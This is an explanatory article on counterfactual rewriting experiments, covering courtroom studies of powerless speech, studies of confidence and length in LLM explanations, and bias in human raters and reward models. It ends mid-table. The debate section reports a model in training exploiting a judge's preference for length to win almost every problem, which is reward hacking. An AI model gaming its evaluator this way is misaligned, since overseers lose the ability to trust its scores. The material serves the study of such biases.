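# Counterfactual rewriting experiments: the same argument in different styles, and how judges respond

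## What a counterfactual rewriting experiment measures

A counterfactual rewriting experiment tests whether the presentation of an argument changes how people or machines judge it. The researcher rewrites a text to change one feature of its style, such as tone, length, expressed confidence or layout, and compares the verdicts on the two versions. The rewrite is counterfactual because it stands in for the text the author would have written had that feature been different. The judge is whoever scores a text or picks between two, such as a mock juror, a survey respondent or a language model.

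Researchers ran experiments of this kind on courtroom testimony in the 1970s. The design gained a second use when AI developers began to rely on language models to grade other models' answers, and on reward models, which learn from human preferences to assign responses numerical scores. Developers train new systems to raise these scores, so if a judge gives polished writing higher scores, the systems can learn to write that way.

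An invented argument about school hours shows the main difficulty. Here is a plain version:

> Starting school later may reduce car crashes among teenage drivers. Two counties moved the first bell to 8:30, and crashes fell the next year. Our county should try it for a year.

And a confident, polished one:

> Starting school later reduces car crashes among teenage drivers. After two counties moved their start time to 8:30, crashes fell sharply the following year. Our county should make the same change.

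| Plain | Confident and polished | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Consider the record | Presentation only |
| moved the first bell | shifted the opening bell | Presentation only |
| the next year | the following year | Presentation only |
| may reduce | reduces | The claim: a possibility becomes a fact |
| fell | fell sharply | The evidence: the drop now has a size |
| try it for a year | adopt the change | The conclusion: a trial becomes a policy |

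A reader who marks the second version down may be judging well, for reasons unrelated to style, because two counties are thin support for "reduces". The content (or substance) of a text is its claims, reasons, evidence and conclusion. It also includes how strongly the text asserts each claim, where that changes what would make the claim true. Style is how the text presents that content.

Readers mostly agree on which edits change a claim and which change only its style. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed three annotators pairs of scientific sentences that differed by a single edit, without telling them which sentence was the original. A majority judged that removing a hedge made the sentence claim more than its evidence allowed in 48 of 58 cases, and that a more formal register left the claim unchanged in 54 of 55. The size of an edit doesn't determine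 whether the claim changes, because a two-word edit can change it and a fully rewritten paragraph can preserve it. What counts as style also depends on the judge's task. Formality is style when the judge is asked whether the evidence supports a claim, but substance when the judge is asked about tone.

### Why correlations do not settle the matter

The easier method of comparing scores that judges have already given to confident and less confident texts doesn't separate the effect of style from the quality of the argument. People who reason carefully often write carefully too, so a judge who cares only about the argument will still give good prose higher marks on average. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with reward models. If the negative reviews in a data set happen to contain more typos and sloppier formatting, comparing average scores mixes the effect of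 those flaws into the effect of sentiment. The comparison can even show a large "effect of sentiment" for a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment.

Real data show the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues fitted simple predictors using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of choices between pairs of chatbot answers, where guessing would reproduce half. The votes alone don't show whether voters reward length and layout or whether better answers also tend to be longer and neater.

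Randomly assigning readers to texts does not remove confounding between features of the texts. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) explains that an experiment that hands out existing documents with and without a feature estimates the effect of documents that have the feature, which may differ from the effect of the feature itself. *Text-Transport* (2023) calls the first the natural effect and the second the isolated effect. For example, optimism tends to come with positive emotion, so the natural effect of optimism includes part of the effect of positive emotion. A rewriting experiment is designed to estimate the isolated effect.

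### The average treatment effect

Statisticians write the quantity of interest as

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

Y(1) is a text with the target attribute, the feature of style under study, and Y(0) is the same text without it. R is the judge's verdict, and E means the average over all the texts. The average treatment effect is the verdict on the version with the attribute minus the verdict on the version without it, averaged over all the texts. If three plain arguments score 6, 5 and 8, and their confident versions score 7, 5 and 7, the differences are +1, 0 and −1, so the average treatment effect is zero even though two of the three scores changed.

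Normally only the version the author wrote exists. Medicine has the same problem, since a patient either takes the drug or does not. A rewriting experiment supplies the missing version, and its estimate can be no better than that version. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, point to a deeper obstacle, which is that a text's wording determines whether it has the attribute. No text can therefore gain the attribute while everything else about it stays the same. Researchers have to decide which features to hold fixed, such as topic, claims and length. Fixing more features isolates the attribute better but leaves fewer pairs of texts that match on all of them.

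The direction of the change can also matter. Reber and colleagues distinguish between removing an attribute from texts that had it and adding it to texts that lacked it, and find that the effects can differ substantially.

### Three ways to make the versions

The most conservative method inserts a phrase and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. For example, a researcher can put "I am not sure, but" in front of an answer. Such a phrase is an epistemic marker, which expresses the speaker's certainty or doubt. The method works for attributes that a phrase can convey, which seldom include tone and organisation. An inserted phrase can also add a claim. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences with filler, the model added expressions such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence never established.

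Rewriting a text can change attributes that run through all of it. For example, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to make a text more polished by changing only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, while leaving all facts, numbers, arguments and conclusions alone. A separate instruction is to make a text about 50% longer with redundant phrasing and restated points. If the model follows these instructions, the wording changes but the claims and reasoning stay the same.

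Rewriters often make off-target changes, which are changes to anything other than the target attribute. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever attribute it is supposed to alter. They compare a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite so that such side effects cancel. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites meant to add rich formatting or references, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

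In the third method, a writer composes every version from scratch, using the same brief. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) used a language model to write several abstracts of the same research, each under a different persona, such as a cautious, visionary or technical author. All the versions then come from one writer, and none has the advantages or flaws of a human original. But because only the brief is fixed, the visionary abstract may include different details than the cautious one, so the versions the judge reads may differ in content as well as style.

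Ben-Michael and Branson treat the choice among methods as a trade-off between internal validity, which means that the measured difference comes from the attribute, and external validity, which means that the result holds for texts outside the experiment. Texts sampled freely from a model can be representative, but they reproduce correlations that confound the comparison. For example, posts with profanity may also be about different topics than posts without it. A few carefully matched texts avoid this confounding, but the results may not generalise. Rewriting many existing texts is a reasonable compromise, and they show how to favour source texts whose two versions are alike, on average, in their other measured features.

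### Checks and controls

A content check tests whether the two versions make the same claims. Without one, a researcher can mistake a judge's fair response to a changed claim for bias. Chen and colleagues used separate families of models to write, screen and judge the edits, and had people decide whether the meaning had changed, because two models might miss the same changes. People are imperfect judges of meaning too. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers accepted 81.8% of rewrites as consistent with the originals but agreed poorly on which ones.

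A manipulation check tests whether the rewrite changed the target attribute as intended. Without one, a finding of no effect is ambiguous. For example, if a rewrite meant to sound more confident doesn't change the judge's response, confidence may not affect the judge, or the rewrite may not have made the text more confident. Such failures in rewriting are common enough to matter. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to turn one-time observations into standing facts, annotators judged that only 26 of 45 edits had the intended effect.

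A paraphrase control is a rewrite that changes the wording but not the target attribute. It measures the effect of rewriting itself. Without this control, the measured effect of the target attribute also includes the effects of fixed typos and smoother sentences. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their judges an unchanged copy of each research idea, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric, alongside versions in various styles.

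The noise floor is how much a judge's verdicts vary when it judges the same text more than once. A language model's verdicts can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make it always choose the most likely next word. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same two answers to each of 500 prompts, with the same instructions. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

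Judges sometimes change their verdicts when they reread the same text, so a researcher who counts every changed verdict will credit the rewrite with changes that a second reading would have produced anyway. Yorke corrects for this by subtracting the noise floor, which is the average disagreement between unchanged runs. When she gave the judge new criteria, 26.9% of outcomes changed, only 6.7 percentage points more than the noise floor. The floor has to be measured separately for each judge because it varies between models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports rates from 0.13% for one Claude model to between 5% and 10% for another.

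### Scores, preferences and correct answers

Experiments record the judge's response in three ways, and results in one form can't be converted into another. The simplest is a shift in score. Ji and colleagues write an idea as a pair ⟨S, T⟩, where S is its substance and T its style. The shift is the restyled idea's score minus the original's, J(S, T′) − J(S, T), and it should stay close to zero if the judge attends only to substance. The importance of a shift depends on the spread of the scores. Half a point on a ten-point scale can decide who gets funding when many proposals score near the cut-off, but it can make no difference when the scores are far apart.

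The preference rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the version with the attribute. If the content is equal and the order of the texts is balanced, 50% means no preference overall. The rate measures how consistently the judge prefers the attribute, but not how strongly. A judge that always finds the longer version slightly better will have a rate of 100% for length.

Testing whether the judge is right is a separate task that requires questions with known answers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* lengthened only the wrong answer in each pair, so any bias towards length would appear as a loss of accuracy. A wrong answer can gain a point from its new style without changing the judge's decision, if it still ranks below the right one.

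Indifference to style is also not enough to make a good judge, since a judge that gives every text the same score would pass any test of that indifference. Both Ji and colleagues and Chen and colleagues therefore add edits that change the substance. Chen and colleagues compared seven language-model judges at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of surface edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of surface edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Removing a hedge, such as by changing "may reduce" to "reduces", changed the verdict 21.0% of the time.

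### AI safety via debate

These measurements matter for a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two models to argue against each other in short statements while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In later experiments, a weaker model often replaces the human. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not find the answer alone can still recognise the honest side. If presentation sways the judge, training will reward it, and the more persuasive debater can beat the truthful one. The evidence on judges is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to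 57.6%, while weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes did worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and found that debate made it less prone to exploit the judge's errors than training without an opponent. In preliminary runs, however, the critic's replies kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes left critiques too little room to make their point.

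## Courtroom testimony in powerful and powerless speech

A jury often has to choose between opposing accounts that it can't check, much like the judge in an AI debate. In the 1970s, researchers in North Carolina tested whether a witness's way of speaking affects how people receive the testimony. Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr (1978), in *Speech style and impression formation in a court setting*, presented one witness's testimony with and without hedges, hesitations and similar forms. Participants found the witness more credible when the testimony left these out.

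*The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) describes two styles of testimony found in more than 150 hours of criminal trials, which the research group taped in Durham County in the summer of 1974. Some witnesses often used hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("uh", "um"), polite forms ("sir"), a questioning tone in statements, and intensifiers ("very", "definitely"). These features tended to occur together. The linguist Robin Lakoff had described a similar style as women's language, and women in the Durham trials did use it more than men. But it was most common among poor and uneducated witnesses, and expert witnesses of both sexes used little of it. The researchers therefore called it powerless speech, and called speech with few of these features powerful.

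### The 1978 experiment

The researchers started from the testimony of a woman who had spoken in the powerless style at a manslaughter trial. She had been riding in an ambulance with a critically ill friend when a car hit it, and the friend died soon afterwards. The researchers changed names, dates and places, cut the lawyers' objections, and presented the case as a civil suit so that participants could decide on damages. Actors recorded the testimony, closely imitating the original speech, and then recorded it again without most of the powerless features. This second, powerful version is the counterfactual rewrite, made mainly by deletion. The researchers also made a second pair of tapes with a man as the witness.

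As a manipulation check, the researchers counted the features on each tape. The woman's powerless tape had 22 hedges, 73 hesitations and 35 intensifiers, compared with 2, 13 and none on her powerful tape. The powerless tapes also ran about two minutes longer, at nine and a half minutes, which complicates the comparison. The man's powerless tape had fewer hesitations and intensifiers than the woman's because the researchers thought her mannerisms would sound abnormal from a man, so the tapes can't show whether listeners penalise the same speech more in one sex.

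Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5. Conley and colleagues report these averages:

| Question about the witness | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing? | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth? | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent? | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
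| Intelligent? | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy? | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The powerful style raised every rating, by 1.35 to 2.80 points. All the differences were statistically significant except the difference in how convincing listeners found the woman, which narrowly missed the usual threshold. Listeners still tended to believe the witnesses who used the powerless style, though less strongly.

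Erickson and colleagues also had participants read the testimony. King's dissertation reviewing this research, *Power of Speech Styles* (2013), reports similar results for tapes and transcripts. The similarity matters because an actor who drops the "uhs" may also sound more assured, and a transcript removes the voice. In a thesis on witness testimony, Lisko found that a witness with powerful nonverbal delivery and powerless wording was more credible than one with the reverse combination.

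The damages participants awarded are the closest measure of whether they accepted the witness's side. King describes a complicated pattern, in which powerful testimony generally led to larger awards. The witness was a friend of the patient whose family was suing, so larger awards suggest that the style affected the outcome as well as participants' impression of the witness.

All these averages cover many participants but only one piece of testimony, so the experiment shows that style mattered for this witness's account but not how much the effect would vary across other accounts.

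The group later repeated the experiment with the same tapes but varied the instructions to the jury. One third of the participants heard a standard instruction. Another third also heard that people's ways of speaking may reflect their background. The rest heard both, plus examples of powerless speech and a reminder that some people are habitually cautious. Neither addition significantly reduced the effect. The gap in how convincing the man seemed was 2.21 points after the standard instruction and 2.57 after the most detailed one. Conley and colleagues conclude that instructions are unlikely to solve the problem. But even the most detailed instruction left jurors to decide whether a witness's vague phrasing came from habit, ignorance or evasion, so a juror could follow it and still count hedges against the witness.

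### Whether the testimony stayed the same

Conley and colleagues state that both versions contained exactly the same factual information, but they report no separate content check. O'Barr (1995), in *Linguistic Evidence*, prints transcripts of both styles, which lets readers compare them. Even the short examples in *The Power of Language* contain several kinds of edit:

| Powerless | Powerful | What the edit changes |
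|---|---|---|
| "uh", "you know" | (nothing) | Presentation only |
| "All my life, really" | "All my life" | Presentation only |
| "it seems like it was about" twenty minutes | "Twenty minutes" | The claim: an estimate becomes a figure |
| "Yes, I guess I do" | "Yes" | The claim: a doubtful answer becomes a firm one |
| "my friend, Mrs. Davis" | "Mrs. Davis" | A detail: the witness no longer mentions the friendship |

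Leaving the friendship out of the testimony probably did little harm, since participants had already read that the witness was the patient's friend. The hedges are a bigger problem, because a juror can reasonably give an estimate less weight than a definite figure. Hesitations such as "uh" don't change the witness's claims. On the woman's tapes, hesitations made up 60 of the 121 extra features in the powerless version, and hedges made up 20, but we can't tell from these counts which features lowered the ratings.

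A standard California instruction quoted by Conley and colleagues allows jurors to consider a witness's manner when they judge truthfulness. A long pause might be a sign of poor memory, in which case it is evidence about the witness even though it doesn't change the content of the testimony. The researchers worried that, because powerless speech depends on social status, jurors who treat it as a sign of unreliability will give less weight to testimony from witnesses who are poor.

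In another of the group's experiments, a witness gave the same evidence either in long answers or in short replies to many questions. Undergraduates rated a man's competence at 1.58 when he gave long answers and −0.29 when he gave short ones. Law students' ratings of a woman showed a similar difference, but there was no clear difference when undergraduates rated a woman or law students rated a man. Further analysis suggested that listeners took long answers as a sign that the lawyer trusted the witness.

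Another experiment compared ordinary formal speech with "hypercorrect" speech, in which a witness tries to use formal words but misuses them. Listeners found the hypercorrect witness less convincing (2.05, against 3.19 for the formal witness) and much less qualified to discuss the patient's health. Here too, style and substance can be hard to separate. The researchers first noticed this style in an ambulance attendant who called an unconscious woman "comatose", which is a medical error that listeners could fairly hold against a witness.

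### Separating hedges from hesitations

Over the next three decades, Lawrence Hosman and several co-authors varied the features separately. In *Language Style and Sex Bias in the Courtroom*, Wright and Hosman (1983) tested hedges and intensifiers in written testimony. According to King, participants rated witnesses who hedged as less attractive, a measure that included seeming strong and active, and rated women who hedged as less credible than men who hedged. They rated women who used intensifiers as more attractive. Neither feature affected how much participants blamed the witness.

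*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (Hosman and Wright, 1987) offers the comparison most relevant to the 1978 experiment. Participants read one of four versions of testimony about a car accident, with many or few hedges and many or few hesitations such as "uh". The version with few of both got the highest ratings for authoritativeness and attractiveness. King reports that hesitations alone also lowered ratings of character, and that hedges and hesitations each made the defendant seem guiltier. Powerless speech can therefore affect how people judge both the speaker and the case even when it contains few hedges.

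Hosman (1989), in *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifiers*, compared every combination of these features with a message containing the full set of powerless forms. Only the two versions with few hedges and few hesitations differed significantly from that message, one with many intensifiers and one with few. Many hedges alone, or many hesitations alone, made a message hard to distinguish from fully powerless speech. King reports that Hosman and Siltanen (1994) also found that adding more powerless features to a message didn't increase the effect. Because the effects aren't additive, no one can isolate the effect of pure style in the 1978 result by estimating the hedges' share and subtracting it.

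Intensifiers seem not to belong among the features of powerless speech. Hosman and Siltanen (2006), in *Powerful and Powerless Language Forms*, compared four types of message and found that participants rated speakers who used intensifiers most positively and those who used hedges most negatively. Erickson and colleagues may therefore have removed a harmless or even helpful feature along with the harmful ones.

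The ranking of hedges and hesitations is less settled. Bradac and Mulac (1984) had participants rate statements from a job interview, using four sets of messages so that the results would not depend on one text. Participants rated hesitations as the least powerful and effective, with hedges and tag questions ("doesn't it?") also near the bottom. They rated polite forms close to powerful speech.

### From impressions to persuasion

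People can think less of a speaker and still accept the argument, and the evidence that powerless speech makes arguments less persuasive is weaker than the evidence that it makes people think less of the speaker. King reports that Gibbons, Busch and Bradac (1991) found no effect of style on readers' agreement with a proposal for university exams, although powerful speakers seemed more competent and in control. Holtgraves and Lasky (1999) found that listeners agreed more with the powerful version of a recorded speech on the same subject. Other researchers found that style had more influence on audiotape than in writing, but *Language power and persuasion* reports that style affected attitudes to a new electronics product in both print and video.

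Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen (2002), in *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition*, measured both kinds of effect. They gave 115 students a speech in favour of raising a university's parking fees by $100 a year. The speech had strong or weak arguments, and the powerless versions contained 15 or 16 hedges, hesitations and tag questions. Style accounted for 26% of the variation in how much control over others the speaker seemed to have, and for 24% of the variation in apparent self-control. These are large effects, but the scale for control over others included the words "powerful" and "authoritative", which the researchers had also used in a pretest to confirm that the two styles differed. It also included "certain", and speakers who hedge are openly saying they are uncertain. Part of the large effect on this scale may therefore just reflect that readers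 noticed the hedges.

Style had a much smaller effect on attitudes to the fee increase. Argument strength accounted for 13% of the variation, while a standard analysis found no significant effect of style. A path analysis, which also estimates indirect effects through readers' thoughts about the speech, did find a direct effect of style, with a standardised size of 0.25 compared with 0.31 for argument strength.

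Even that effect may be partly due to differences in substance. In the strong-argument speech, a professor reports a link between higher fees and better parking facilities "in virtually every case". The powerless version changes this to "in some cases", which weakens the evidence itself. It also changes the claim that the increase "would" pay for repairs to "might". Hosman and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's view that qualifiers are part of an argument. In their pretest, style made no significant difference to how strong and sound 29 students rated the arguments. The pretest was a useful check on content, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

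Hesitations give a cleaner test because they don't weaken the evidence. Smith, Siltanen and Hosman (1998), in *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, found that the effect of hesitations on attitudes depended on the speaker's expertise. Hosman and colleagues report that frequent hesitations made experts less persuasive but made no difference for speakers with low or moderate expertise. According to King, Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) also found that hesitations, hedges and tag questions each reduced agreement when used alone, if the subject was highly relevant to the audience. Style alone can therefore reduce agreement, at least under some conditions.

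The effects of powerless language also depend on the social setting. In King's own experiment, it made speakers seem less dynamic and less in control when participants saw an exchange as a matter of dominance, but these effects were much less apparent when the exchange was more about affiliation. Most of the early studies presented courtroom scenes on paper or tape, and courtrooms are closer to the dominance setting.

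A better impression does not always help the speaker. Bradac, Hemphill and Tardy (1981) asked participants to assign blame for an injury in a bar fight. King reports that participants who read only the plaintiff's or only the defendant's testimony blamed a powerful speaker more than a powerless one. When other participants read both sides, with one witness speaking in each style, style did not affect the blame.

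## Explanations made longer, shorter, surer or less sure

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't check the answer. In *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the confidence and length of the explanations that language models gave for their answers. A fuller version of the study appeared in 2025 as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Its second experiment used nine versions of each explanation. Every question had a known answer, so the researchers could test whether an explanation helped people recognise correct answers or only made them more trusting.

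### Nine versions of each explanation

The experiment had three parts, each with a different model. Sixty participants judged GPT-3.5's answers to questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and another 60 judged PaLM 2's answers to questions from the same collection. A further 59 judged GPT-4o's short answers to trivia questions. Participants read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and then answered the question themselves.

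The researchers first recorded each model's answer and its internal confidence, the probability it assigned to that answer. They then told the model which answer it had given and asked it to explain why it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each explanation came in three lengths: a long one, a short one, and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words, the median short one had 34, and the bare statements had about nine.

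No participant saw the same question twice, and the researchers balanced the versions of each question across participants, so confident wording was no more common with correct answers than with incorrect ones.

The researchers also chose questions that covered a wide range of the models' internal confidence, so the models were often wrong. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o on 63%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) explains that this matters because people who believe everything a model writes look like good judges when the model is nearly always right.

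Most participants knew too little to check the answers. In the first round of the study, which used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 32% of the time and the model was right 45% of the time.

### Confidence rises without better judgement

The wording of the explanations had a large effect on participants' confidence in the answers. In the first round, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave GPT-3.5's answers an average 77% chance of being correct, and PaLM 2's 75%. When the explanations began with an expression of doubt, these averages fell to 52% and 48%. The Bayes factor for both differences was above 100, meaning that the data were over 100 times more likely if the wording made a difference than if it made none.

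The participants who saw the unsure explanations also saw confident ones on other questions. The contrast may have drawn their attention to the wording and made its effect larger than it would be for someone reading a single answer.

Longer explanations also raised confidence. To find out whether they helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. It considers every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer:

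AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer got the higher rating) ÷ (all pairs)

Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Suppose a reader gives two correct answers ratings of 80% and 60%, and two incorrect answers 70% and 50%. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. If longer explanations raise all four ratings by ten points, the reader is more confident but no better at spotting mistakes, and the AUC is still 0.75.

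The experiment produced a similar pattern. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with a Bayes factor of 0.23, so the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference to discrimination than if it did. Accuracy didn't justify the extra confidence either, because the models had chosen their answers before writing any explanations.

This comparison partly avoids the problem of matching content. A 115-word explanation contains reasons that a nine-word statement lacks, so a rise in confidence alone would not show that readers were responding to length. But if the reasons had helped these readers judge the answers, the AUC should have risen too. Experts might have learned more from the same reasons, though participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did only slightly better than the others, and that difference could easily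 have been due to chance.

It is less clear that length itself raised confidence. The first round compared only long and short explanations, with 40 participants per model. For GPT-3.5, there was no evidence that length mattered at any level of confidence. For PaLM 2, longer explanations raised participants' confidence when the explanation was worded as unsure (Bayes factor above 100). People may respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its length. The comparison with bare statements cannot settle this, because those statements both leave out the reasons and use fewer words.

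### The collision question

The models wrote the nine versions separately, and the instructions made differences in reasoning likely, because explaining low confidence requires reasons for doubt and explaining high confidence requires supporting reasons.

Steyvers and colleagues print all of GPT-3.5's explanations for one physics question. A moving cart hits a stationary cart and sticks to it, and the question asks what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. The correct answer, which GPT-3.5 chose, is [A], velocity. Five of the versions show how much the content varied:

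| Version | Reasoning | Difference in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sure, long | The carts stick together, so they share a velocity. Their masses differ, so their momentum and kinetic energy differ too. | Supports the answer and rules out the alternatives |
| Sure, short | Velocity is "conserved in collisions" | Relies on a false law of physics |
| Unsure, long | The carts might move in different directions, but they stick together, so [A] is most likely | Adds a mistaken doubt, then answers it |
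| Unsure, short | The carts' velocities may change in the collision. "The correct answer is [D]." | Switches to a wrong answer |
| Unsure, bare statement | None | Drops the reasoning |

Two objects that are stuck together can't move in different directions, so the doubt in the long unsure version is an error. A reader who noticed it might trust the model less because of the physics mistake. The short unsure version is worse because it first names [A] and then endorses [D], linear momentum. Someone who rates it low may be reacting to that contradiction.

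In another example, the unsure explanation contains evidence that the answer is wrong. The question is which of four chemical compounds has the wrong name, and GPT-3.5 picks Fe(NO3)3, which is listed as iron(III) nitrate. The long unsure version includes the fact that this name is correct, which means that GPT-3.5's answer is wrong. According to the sure version, the name should be iron(III) nitrate "not iron(II) nitrate", although the second name never appears in the question. Readers would have been right to trust the unsure version less because of what it revealed about the answer, regardless of its tone.

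Two questions out of hundreds don't show how often the reasoning changed, but they do show that we can't attribute the whole effect of the unsure versions to their wording. The bare statements are a cleaner test of confidence because they differ only in whether they describe the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Even so, these are different claims about how certain the model is.

### Rewriting one explanation

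The third experiment came closer to a true counterfactual rewrite. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 their own ordinary explanations and told them to rewrite each one as if they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. Eighty-one people took part, and the design did not vary length.

The unsure rewrite of the collision answer keeps the original physics almost word for word, adding "I am not entirely sure, but I believe" at the start and "based on my understanding" near the end. The rewrites of the chemistry answer also keep the original, mistaken reasoning, but the unsure one concludes only that the name may be wrong. That is a weaker claim, though a model probably can't express doubt about an answer without weakening some claim.

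The wording again strongly influenced participants' confidence. This is better evidence than the second experiment gave that people respond to expressions of doubt themselves, since the unsure versions no longer needed new arguments. Steyvers and colleagues did not run a similar test for length, in which a model would lengthen or shorten one explanation while keeping the same reasons.

### When expressed doubt is informative

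A hedge can be useful evidence if the model is more likely to hedge when it is wrong. The researchers simulated a model of this kind by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5 in the second experiment, they kept ratings of unsure explanations when internal confidence was 65% or lower, and ratings of sure explanations when it was above 75%. In between, they kept the "somewhat sure" ones. The match improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones:

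| AUC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People reading ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People reading matched explanations | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The gap between the first two rows shows that ordinary explanations leave out much of what the models' probabilities reveal about their errors. Matched wording closes over half the gap for GPT-3.5 and about a third for PaLM 2. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the average AUC was 0.649, still higher than for ordinary explanations.

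Matched wording also reduced overconfidence. The researchers grouped people's confidence ratings into bands and measured the average gap between confidence and the model's accuracy in each. For GPT-3.5, the gap fell from 26 percentage points with ordinary explanations to 15 with matched ones.

A reader who ignored all expressions of confidence would lose this benefit. Sensitivity to them is therefore useful when the wording is honest, even though it looks like a bias when the wording is random. The reader usually cannot tell which is the case. Length is different, because nothing in the experiment suggests that longer explanations accompanied better answers.

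### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), tested whether an assertive tone makes people miss errors when they rate the output of language models. AI developers collect such ratings to evaluate and train their models. The researchers gave five models a hidden instruction to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Two other instructions asked for complex or simple language. The models wrote 1,500 texts in all, consisting of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

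One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the texts and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A second group rated overall quality. A third rated how assertive and complex the texts were, to check whether the style instructions had worked. They had, but the two qualities did not vary independently, since people also rated simple texts as less assertive. The researchers checked a sample of 300 texts to estimate the true error rate.

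These are the percentages of texts with a factual error, leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer:

| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 22.3 |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The pattern was similar for inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request), where the gap was 6.0 points for cautious texts and 16.7 for assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors.

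The gap widened partly because the assertive texts contained more errors to miss, but this can't explain the whole result. In texts written with no special instruction, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers. At that rate, they would have reported errors in about 5% of the assertive texts, more than twice the actual figure. In the cautious texts, they reported over half as many as the researchers.

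The estimates of true error rates are rough. A sample of 300 texts gives about 60 for each of the five conditions, so each rate in the researchers' column is based on about 15 errors or fewer. The researchers also acknowledge that their judgements are not strictly unbiased.

The texts varied far more than the explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study, because the models wrote a new answer under each instruction. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model's ordinary answer was to prick the berries and put them in a jar with sugar and spices. Its assertive answer was to boil them with sugar and water, and its cautious answer was that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to contain fewer factual claims that could be wrong.

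This makes the study weak evidence about tone alone. Its finding about raters is more robust because it comes from comparing crowdworkers with more careful readers of the same kind of text. If developers train models on ratings like these, they will under-penalise errors in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.68) between assertiveness and overall quality ratings, but they note that raters may have seen better answers as more assertive.

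### Later experiments on tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, kept the content much closer to constant. They took a model's explanations of moral judgements about an image and a short scenario, and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into some of them. They then changed the tone by swapping individual words, using words such as "might" or "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" or "obvious" in the confident one. Each of the 800 participants saw only one explanation, so nobody could compare tones.

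| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
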